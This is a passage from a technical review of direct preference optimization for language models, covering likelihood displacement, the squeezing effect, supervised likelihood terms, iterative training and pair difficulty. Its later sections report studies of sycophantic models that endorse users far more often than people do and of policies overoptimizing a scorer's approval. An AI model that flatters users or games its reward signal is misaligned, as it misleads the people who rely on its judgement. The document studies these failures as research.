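The same researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was preferred; otherwise, a reward model determined the preferred answer. The researchers aimed only to increase refusals and did not try to keep the models helpful.

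Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and some of the probability shifted to complying with the request.

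A filtering experiment supports this explanation. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Training on less data might explain a smaller drop, but not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, DPO lowered refusal rates again.

This result matters for iterative DPO because the models had generated their own pairs. The failure occurred even though the samples were fresh and the ranking was mostly sensible.

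### The squeezing effect

Similar answers are one cause of displacement. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another, which depends on how unlikely the rejected answer already is.

Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $r$ by changing the model's token scores directly. The score of $r$ falls by $\eta(1-\pi_r)$, and the score of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta\pi_i$. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows the probabilities after one step with $\eta=1$, when the rejected token is the least likely or the most likely one.

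| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15.0% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but B and C together lose about eight points, and all of the lost probability goes to A. If B was part of a good answer, training has made that answer less likely even though it was never labeled as bad. Pushing down A instead makes every alternative more likely.

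DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If each answer were a single token and training changed the scores directly, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel, and only those two tokens' scores would change. In longer answers, once the two diverge, the model predicts later tokens from different preceding text, so the pushes act on different predictions and their side effects no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for the one-token case and acknowledge that it is more complicated in longer answers.

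To find where the lost probability went, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO. They then recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight training passes, so the model was giving much more probability to its top tokens, whether or not those tokens were good.

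Mouiche and Bahi found the same effect in 2026. In their Pythia run, the model's top choices gained 5.85 nats while unrelated answers lost 27.55. When they weakened the push on rejected answers that were already very unlikely, the chosen answers gained about 1.2 nats instead of losing 11.9. This is good evidence that the push on rejected answers makes the chosen answers less likely, at least in that model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that handle both images and text when the rejected answer is an "easy negative".

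The effect can also reinforce itself, because each update makes the rejected answer less likely and the next update more harmful. DPO limits this by giving a pair less weight as its log-probability gap widens, but the weight shrinks slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose gap has widened by 14 nats still has about 40% of its original weight.

The low starting probability of rejected answers may not fully explain why chosen answers become less likely, though. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected one started out more likely. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, and ChatGPT preferred the resulting model in 69% of comparisons after four passes of DPO. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 12.2 nats, slightly more than with ordinary DPO.

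Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether the effect of a single step explains a whole training run. They took the final model's answers to new prompts and checked, at earlier points in training, whether the push on chosen answers or the push on rejected answers was moving the model towards them. On prompts similar to the training data, the push on chosen answers contributed most of the movement. On a different set of prompts, the push on chosen answers contributed more early in training, and the push on rejected answers contributed more later. Removing the push on rejected answers early in training lowered the win rate, so it seems to be useful even when it moves the model away from its final answers.

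This test measures what shapes the final model's answers, not why the chosen answers lose probability, so it doesn't disprove squeezing. But it is a reason to doubt that lowering the probability of a rejected answer is always harmful.

### Why some decline is expected

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a decline can be a normal result of DPO. They treat each token as an action in reinforcement learning. A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking an action, and they show that a language model's token scores can be read as one. If $V(s)$ is the value of continuing optimally from the text $s$, allowing for the KL penalty, the trained policy satisfies

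$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. The left side is the token's implicit reward. It is positive only if the token leads to a better outcome than $V(s)$ already allowed for, so a decent token can have a negative one.

Summing this over an answer gives the answer's total reward minus $V$ at the prompt, where $V$ equals the $\beta\log Z(x)$ of the original derivation. An answer should therefore become less likely whenever its reward is below this threshold, even if it was the preferred one in its pair. Suppose the reference model gives three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.77. At the optimum, the middle answer falls from 30% to 2%, although it is preferred in any pair with the worst answer. This drop is harmless because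 the best answer rises from 10% to 98%.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive what happens on average. For answers sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. If two answers go from 50% each to 80% and 20%, one gains 0.47 nats and the other loses 0.92, for an average loss of 0.22. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, which makes those answers typical of its output. The average then applies to them, and they should lose probability.

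The summarization experiments in the same paper fit this account. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell when the model was fine-tuned first. Without that step, both rewards showed little trend, and the rewards of chosen answers stayed above zero.

But the argument strictly applies only if the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, and fine-tuning achieves this only roughly. It also doesn't show how far the probability of the chosen answers can fall or which answers become more likely instead. In Razin's models, the chosen token became less likely even without the initial fine-tuning, so the argument can't be the full explanation. Kim and colleagues found that many of the chosen answers became less likely when they took one training step on many pairs together instead of on a single pair. They attribute this partly to spillover between answers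 with similar meanings.

A decline in the chosen answer's probability is harmless if the lost probability goes to paraphrases of that answer or to better answers. Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. The chosen answer's log-probability doesn't show where the lost probability went, so a developer has to sample from the trained policy and check what it now writes.

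### From lost probability to degenerate text

Squeezing may explain some familiar failures, such as answers collapsing onto a few phrasings that no pair ever rewarded. If training keeps strengthening the model's top choice for each token, small changes compound over a phrase. For example, if each token in a ten-token stock phrase has a probability of 80%, the model completes the phrase 11% of the time. Raising each probability to 89% increases that to 31%.

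Repetition may arise in the same way. A model that has just written a phrase is often likely to write it again, and sharpening the distribution makes the loop harder to break. Ren and Sutherland suggest this explanation, but they measured token probabilities and didn't test how much of the repetition comes from squeezing.

Formatting can break simply because the loss doesn't change when both answers lose the same amount of log-probability. Suppose both answers contain the required line "Final answer:". If the log-probability of that line falls by 5 nats in both, $z$ and the loss stay the same, but a line that the model used to write 99% of the time would now appear less than 1% of the time. In practice, the shared parameters usually preserve such formatting, but the DPO loss doesn't protect it. Adding a likelihood term does, because it directly rewards the chosen answer's probability.

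### When the model writes both answers, round after round

Sampling both answers from the current policy should reduce squeezing. The policy gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so rejecting one is more like pushing down A in the table than pushing down D. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason on-policy DPO tends to work better.

But Shen and colleagues found in the AIPO experiments that a model's own answers also resemble each other more. Although they measured sentence similarity rather than Razin's score, the result suggests that fresh sampling may weaken one cause of displacement while strengthening the other, the similarity between answers. The refusal experiment shows that similarity can have the larger effect.

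The problem can also occur with fresh data, as results from GRPO show. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often became less likely or only slightly more likely during training, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a "death spiral" in which the likelihood of correct answers keeps falling. In its experiments, incorrect answers were consistently less likely than correct ones after step 80. The paper argues that these unlikely incorrect answers have an outsized effect on similar correct ones. GRPO uses a different loss from DPO, so the effect may differ in size in DPO.

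Repeating the process can make a loss permanent. Suppose the policy gives a good answer 30% of the time, and one round of training lowers that answer's log-probability by 3 nats, which cuts its probability to 1.5%. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in the next round drops from 94% to 11%, so the scorer can rarely choose it. If each round also resets the reference model, $z$ no longer includes the earlier loss.

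New samples can also correct the damage. If probability has moved to harmful answers, some of them will appear in the next round, and an accurate scorer will reject them in favour of refusals. The resulting pairs contrast two different kinds of answer, as few pairs in the first refusal dataset did. Razin and colleagues trained for only one round, so their experiment doesn't show whether further rounds would restore the refusals. Correction also requires varied samples, because no pair can discourage a stock phrase that every sample repeats. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing could have more serious consequences in iterative DPO and self-rewarding training, but they didn't run either.

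A direct report of instability in an iterative loop comes from robotics. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, used iterative DPO as a baseline for their own method of adapting robot policies. The policies were diffusion models, which generate a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The probability of a movement is hard to compute for such a model, so Diffusion-DPO uses the error $m$ in removing noise instead, with a lower error standing for a higher probability:

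$$z=\beta\big[(m_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w}-m^{w})+(m^{l}-m_{\mathrm{ref}}^{l})\big].$$

Suppose all the errors start at 0.10. Reducing the error on the chosen movement to 0.06 increases the bracket by 0.04. Raising that error to 0.11 and the error on the rejected movement to 0.15 increases the bracket by the same amount, but makes the model worse at both movements.

Rho and colleagues found the unmodified loss unstable, even though each round sampled new movements from the current policy. They report that the loss could improve when errors on rejected movements rose, even if errors on the chosen ones didn't fall. They stopped counting increases in the rejected error above 0.02 and penalized any further rise. Training became much more stable, but the fix also included using the previous round's policy as the reference, clipping large gradients and averaging the model's weights over time, so it is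 unclear how much this cap contributed.

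## What does adding a supervised likelihood term do?

The robotics fix limited how far training could lower the probability of the rejected answer. A more common remedy is to add a likelihood term, which trains the model to keep the chosen answer likely. This term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, applied to the chosen answer.

### The combined loss

For a chosen answer of $|y_w|$ tokens, the combined loss is

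$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(z)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The second part averages the negative log-likelihood over the answer's tokens, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The push on the chosen answer's log-probability now has two parts:

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=\beta\,\sigma(-z)+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}.$$

The push on the rejected answer is still $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)$. The table shows the two parts for $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and an answer of 100 tokens.

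| Implicit margin $z$ | Push from DPO | Push from the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.01 |
| 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |

At the start of a round, the likelihood term is only a fifth as strong as the DPO term, but by $z=5$ it is about 15 times as strong. Its effect fades as the probabilities of the chosen tokens approach 1, but a drop in the rejected answer's probability is not enough to make it fade.

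The term doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer gains probability, because the two answers share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small training step on one pair makes its chosen answer less likely only if

$$g_w\cdot g_l>\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)}\Big)\lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

The bracket equals 1 for plain DPO. With the likelihood term added and the numbers above, it is 1.2 at $z=0$, 3.1 at $z=3$ and 16 at $z=5$. So the term gives little protection in the first steps on a pair of very similar answers, and much more once the policy separates them.

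The balance also depends on answer length. At the start of training, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the likelihood term is already as strong as DPO for a 20-token answer, but only 1/500 as strong for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. A value of $\alpha$ that suits short solutions may therefore do almost nothing for long ones. Some versions apply a weight $c$ to the total log-probability instead of the per-token average, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha=c\,|y_w|$. With $c=0.01$, $\alpha$ is 1 at 100 tokens and 5 at 500.

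### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known evidence for the term in an iterative loop comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024). Earlier iterative methods had done little to improve reasoning. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

In each round, the policy wrote 30 solutions per problem, and an answer checker marked them. The researchers added the human-written solution to the right ones so that every problem had at least one. Each problem contributed up to 10 pairs of a right and a wrong solution, for 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in total. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and raised it to 1.3 in the last two, hoping to get more wrong solutions. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference, with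 $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which has competition problems. The table shows accuracy in percent. All the methods in rows two to five used pairs, or chosen answers, from the first round.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen answers only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
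| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised first, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined loss, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Combined loss, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Combined loss, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Combined loss, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On GSM8K, adding the supervised term to DPO increased the gain from 6.2 points to 17.5, while supervised training alone gained 9.6. The log-probabilities may explain why the combination works better. Supervised training on right solutions also made wrong ones more likely, probably because they share much of their text. Plain DPO widened the gap between right and wrong solutions but made the right ones less likely. The combined loss made right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Supervised training before DPO didn't have this effect, so the term has to be applied during preference training.

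The other datasets complicate this explanation. On MATH, plain DPO didn't noticeably lower the probability of the chosen solutions, yet it didn't improve accuracy. Supervised training alone produced most of the first-round improvement there. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO produced most of the improvement, and the supervised term added 2 points. The term may therefore help by teaching the model to imitate correct solutions as well as by preventing displacement.

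Pang and colleagues also tested whether the second round helped only by supplying more pairs. Doubling the pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, short of the 78.0% reached after two rounds. Resetting the reference between rounds also lets the policy move further in two rounds than in one, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference. But the researchers had tried a lower $\beta$ of 0.05, which allows similar movement in one round, and preferred 0.1.

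The sampling error on the GSM8K accuracies is about 1.2 points, so the 11-point gap between plain DPO and the combined loss is far too large to come from the choice of test problems. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it gives no estimate of how much the gap would vary between runs.

### Use in released models

Meta added a supervised likelihood term to the DPO loss when training Llama 3, including the 405-billion-parameter model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Human annotators compared answers from recent versions of the model. Meta set $\beta=0.1$ and gave the likelihood term a weight of 0.2. According to the report, the term preserved the desired format and kept the log-probability of the chosen answers from falling.

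The developers also left special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time. The developers suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The report doesn't compare training with and without the likelihood term, so it shows that the term is practical at a large scale but not how much it helped.

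The loss also works for models that write judgements. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an evaluator based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained to write a critique and a verdict. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the likelihood term and chose 1.

### Why the term can guard against overoptimization

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived the same kind of loss from a different starting point, the problem of choosing a policy when the comparisons leave many answers' rewards uncertain. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO can reach its minimum by giving B no probability and splitting the probability equally between A and C, because no comparison includes C. If the loss also includes a likelihood term for A, the only solution is to give A all the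 probability.

Their general method is cautious. For each policy, it imagines a reward that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look bad relative to some baseline, then picks the policy that does best against this hostile reward:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_b$ from the baseline, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ measures how badly the reward fits the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The constant $\eta$ controls the degree of caution. An answer that no comparison covers can receive a low reward without worsening the fit, so the method avoids relying on it.

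The likelihood term appears in three steps:

1. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the solution.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the $\pi^*$ from the DPO derivation, and its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. This leaves $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_b)]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)$ to minimize.
3. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, cancels $\log Z(x)$ and gives

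$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_b\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

If the baseline consists of the chosen answers, the extra part is a likelihood term with weight $\eta\beta$ that isn't averaged over tokens. Changing $\beta$ in plain DPO can't have the same effect, because it changes only the size of each pair's update, not its direction.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with $N$ comparisons, the policy falls short of any well-covered alternative by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The proof requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward model class that contains the true reward, and an exact solution to the optimization. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the bound also contains a large factor, $(1+e^R)^2$, which exceeds 22,000 at $R=5$. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight of the likelihood term should shrink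 like $1/N$. In practice, developers normally choose a fixed weight by testing a few values.

This caution addresses gaps in the data but doesn't correct a consistent bias in the scorer, which is its most important limit in an iterative loop. If the scorer gives higher scores to long answers, the chosen answers will be long, and the likelihood term will train the policy to produce long answers too.

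The benefit in general chat was small. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on fixed datasets. With the added term, the chosen answers kept a notably higher probability than under DPO, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 21.15% to 23.28% for one model and from 15.36% to 15.51% for the other. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with the term to the DPO ones 56% and 54% of the time on 150 prompts each, with a sampling error of about 4 points. The gain was larger on GSM8K, from 45.3% to 49.9%. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term helps on general instructions without a clear best answer, or when other models wrote the pairs.

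### Copying the chosen answer

The likelihood term trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer, even though a preference only establishes that this answer is better than the rejected one. In the earlier example, the reference model gives three answers, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If a developer samples two answers and discards ties, the middle answer is the chosen one in two thirds of the pairs. A likelihood term on its own would therefore train the policy to give that answer 67% of the time, although the RLHF optimum for $\beta=0.1$ is 2%. Choosing the best of many samples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because even the best sample may have faults.

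Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran into a fault of this kind in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. They wanted a model that endorses users' behaviour in personal conflicts about as often as people do. For each prompt, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B identified three other people the conflict might affect. The policy wrote ten answers, and the frozen copy judged whether the user and each of these people would accept each one. The chosen answer was one that all four would accept, and the rejected answer was one that at least one of them would veto. Training ran for three rounds with the combined loss.

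The researchers tried several weights for the supervised likelihood term on questions asking for advice. The table shows how often the model endorsed the user, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or criticized them. It also shows how often the model answered as if it were a person in the story.

| $\alpha$ | Endorsed the user | Spoke as a person in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
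| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |
| Human answers | 52.7% | – |

Plain DPO left the model far more approving than people are, while adding the supervised term with a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ brought it close to the human level. This comparison may overstate how much the term itself matters, because a larger $\alpha$ also makes the training updates stronger overall. More rounds of training also lowered the endorsement rate, so plain DPO might have lowered it further with more rounds or a higher learning rate.

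On statements of intent to cause harm, 26.7% of the model's answers spoke as a person in the story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training loss caused this. The voice probably entered the training data because they had obtained some of the ten candidates by asking the policy to answer from an affected person's perspective. When both answers in a pair use that voice, DPO should do little to make it more common, but the likelihood term raises its probability along with that of everything else in the chosen answer.

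One more round, using pairs that preferred an assistant's voice to a character's, fixed most of the problem, reducing the rate on harmful statements to 4.9%. That round also used the combined loss, so the problem probably came from the chosen answers that the supervised term trained the model to imitate. Filtering the chosen answers before training could catch such faults.

The term didn't stop the policy from overshooting, either. In a run with $\alpha=0.5$, the endorsement rate on advice questions fell from 83.4% after the first round to 70.1% and then to 45.0%, slightly below the human rate. The researchers suspect that further rounds would overoptimize the policy for the simulated people's approval.

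### Good answers outside the pairs

Keeping the chosen answers likely doesn't ensure that the model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, using a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and eight random seeds. The loss included a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5, and both this term and the preference term averaged log-probabilities over tokens. Training made several passes over a fixed set of 549 synthetic pairs about company filings. In about two thirds of the pairs, the chosen answer was long and detailed, and the rejected answer was shorter and left out its figures and dates.

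Yuan then tested three tasks that each require an exact format. The last column shows how much the correct answer's log-probability changed, in nats per token.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assigning one of five labels to a request | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

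The chosen answers in the training pairs stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. The score on the labelling task still fell by 30 points, with large drops for every seed. In some errors, the model invented a label in the style of the valid ones, such as a name built from words in the request. These invented labels peaked at 20% of answers midway through training and then fell to 11%, while answers that picked a wrong label from the valid ones kept increasing.

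The likelihood term protects the text it trains on, and no pair contained a one-label answer. The term may even have contributed to the damage by teaching the model to imitate long answers. Yuan didn't run a version without the term, so the experiment can't separate its effect from DPO's. The answers in each pair were also easy to tell apart and came from another model, unlike those in most iterative loops. Still, a developer who monitored only the chosen answers' log-probability would have missed the damage, so tests on tasks outside the training data are also needed.

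### Does the term reduce variety?

When the chosen answers are the policy's own, the likelihood term trains the model on its own output. If nobody selected among the samples, the average effect of a first small step would be zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The consistent part of the push therefore comes from selection, which favours responses the scorer rates highly. Chance also reduces variety. Suppose several methods solve a problem equally well, and each round refits the policy exactly to $n$ correct samples. Some methods will appear more often than others by chance, and the probability that two new solutions use different methods is multiplied by $1-1/n$ on average each round. With $n=10$, four rounds would cut that probability by about a third. This estimate is pessimistic because real training doesn't fit each problem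 so closely.

None of these studies measured the variety of a model's answers directly, but Pang and colleagues report some indirect evidence. They had the model answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer, which helps only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, this voting removed 34% of the errors before training and 39% after four rounds. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 23% before training and 9% after three rounds. Training may have made the ARC-Challenge answers more uniform, or the remaining errors may have been ones that voting could not fix. A direct test would count the distinct solution methods used by models trained with and without the term.

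### Other repairs

Some alternatives change the DPO margin instead of adding a second loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose one in *DPO-Shift*, which multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$z_f=\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w)-f\,\Delta(y_l)\big).$$

Under DPO, changes of +2 and −3 nats give the same margin as changes of −10 and −15 nats. With $f=0.9$, the margins become 0.47 and 0.35, so the loss is lower for the first outcome.

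Yang and colleagues prove that the change in the chosen answer's log-probability after one step differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to $(1-f)$ times a weighted average of $g_w\cdot g_l$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and a weaker push on the rejected answer reduces this effect. For Llama 3 8B, this was true of 71% of the pairs they examined. A weaker push also separates the two answers less, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat. Unlike the likelihood term, this method doesn't keep training the policy to copy an answer after it has learned the pair, but it also gives less protection at that stage.

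*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, a loss that replaces each log-probability change $\Delta$ in DPO's margin with $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$. This acts like increasing $\beta$ as an answer becomes less likely. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments, a rejected answer that loses 5 nats contributes 7.4 to the margin, enough to make the pair's loss almost zero. Under DPO, the answer would have to lose 742 nats to contribute as much. SquaredPO therefore does much less to keep pushing answers' probabilities down.

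The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on a fixed set of summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons the resulting summaries won.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. Chosen answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The paper didn't compare SquaredPO with the likelihood term. It also used standard DPO settings, which may have limited SquaredPO's performance.

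Such gains over DPO may not hold up in broader tests. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the likelihood term is strongest in mathematics with checked answers, where the chosen solution is usually worth copying. Developers can also apply a supervised loss to only some pairs, as *MixDPO* does with hard pairs.

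## What makes a pair hard, and do hard pairs teach more than easy ones?

Hard pairs could be the best training data or the worst. A policy has little left to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly, which favours hard pairs. But a pair may also be hard because the scorer put the two answers in the wrong order, or because neither answer is better. Experiments have supported both views, partly because researchers measure difficulty in different ways.

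### Four measures of difficulty

The score gap is the scorer's rating of the chosen answer minus its rating of the rejected one. A pair with a small gap counts as hard. The scorer has already rated the answers, so this measure takes no extra work, but it includes the scorer's errors.

The implicit margin $z$ from the DPO loss is another measure of difficulty, and a pair with a small or negative margin counts as hard. The margin depends on the current policy, so the same pair usually gets easier during training.

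Validation loss is the DPO loss on a pair that the model hasn't trained on. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half, and compute $-\log\sigma(z)$ for every pair in the other half. They then swap the halves and train a second model, so that every pair gets a loss. A high loss means that training on other pairs doesn't help the model with this one. They do this for three random splits, training six models in total, and average the three losses for each pair.

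The "learned step" of a held-out pair is the training step after which its $z$ stays above 0.4. Validation loss is a substitute that takes less compute, and its correlation with the learned step was 0.92 to 0.93. Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, even with different training data and random seeds.

By similarity, a pair is hard when its two answers are very alike. The measure can be the number of shared words, the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), or a score based on the model's hidden representations, such as Razin's CHES score.

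These measures can give different results for the same pair. Suppose the prompt is "A printer produces 12 pages a minute. How many pages does it produce in 7 minutes?" The chosen answer is "12 × 7 = 84, so it prints 84 pages", and the rejected one is "12 × 7 = 82, so it prints 82 pages". An answer checker scores the chosen answer 1 and the rejected one 0.

As an example of the validation loss, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the other pairs are all about tone and layout. Training on them might lower the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 1, so that $z=-0.1$ and the loss is 0.744, slightly above the untrained model's 0.693. If the other pairs were about arithmetic, training might instead raise the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 nat and lower the rejected one's by 9, so that $z=1$ and the loss is 0.313.

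| Measure | Value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 1, the largest possible | Easy |
| Implicit margin before training | 0 | Same as every other pair |
| Validation loss, other pairs about tone | 0.744 | Hard |
| Validation loss, other pairs about arithmetic | 0.313 | Easy |
| Similarity | All but two characters match | Hard |

A filter based on score gaps would keep this pair, and one based on similarity would drop it. The pair isolates a single mistake, which is a reason to keep it, but its nearly identical answers also make likelihood displacement more likely.

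### What the score gap changes

At the start of a round, DPO gives every pair the same weight, whatever the score gap, because resetting the reference sets $z$ to 0 for all of them. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a pair rated 6 and 1 therefore starts with the same weight as one rated 6 and 5.

Similarity does affect the first update. Suppose the gradients of the two log-probabilities have the same length $\lVert g\rVert$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. The size of the pair's first push is then

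$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

With $c=0.9$, it is about a third as large as with $c=0$.

The score gap matters mainly because it affects how often the label is right. Take the earlier model in which a score is true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If two answers' scores differ by $k$ standard deviations of the scores, the chance that the higher-scored answer is really better is

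$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_e}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Score gap, in standard deviations | Errors vary half as much as quality | Errors vary as much as quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 64% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 92% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Pairs with small gaps therefore include many wrong labels, but widening the gap beyond about 2 standard deviations makes the labels only slightly more reliable. This applies only to random errors. If the scorer favours long answers, a wide gap may just reflect a large difference in length.

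### Score gaps in self-generated pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on self-generated pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They took four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those scoring closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$.

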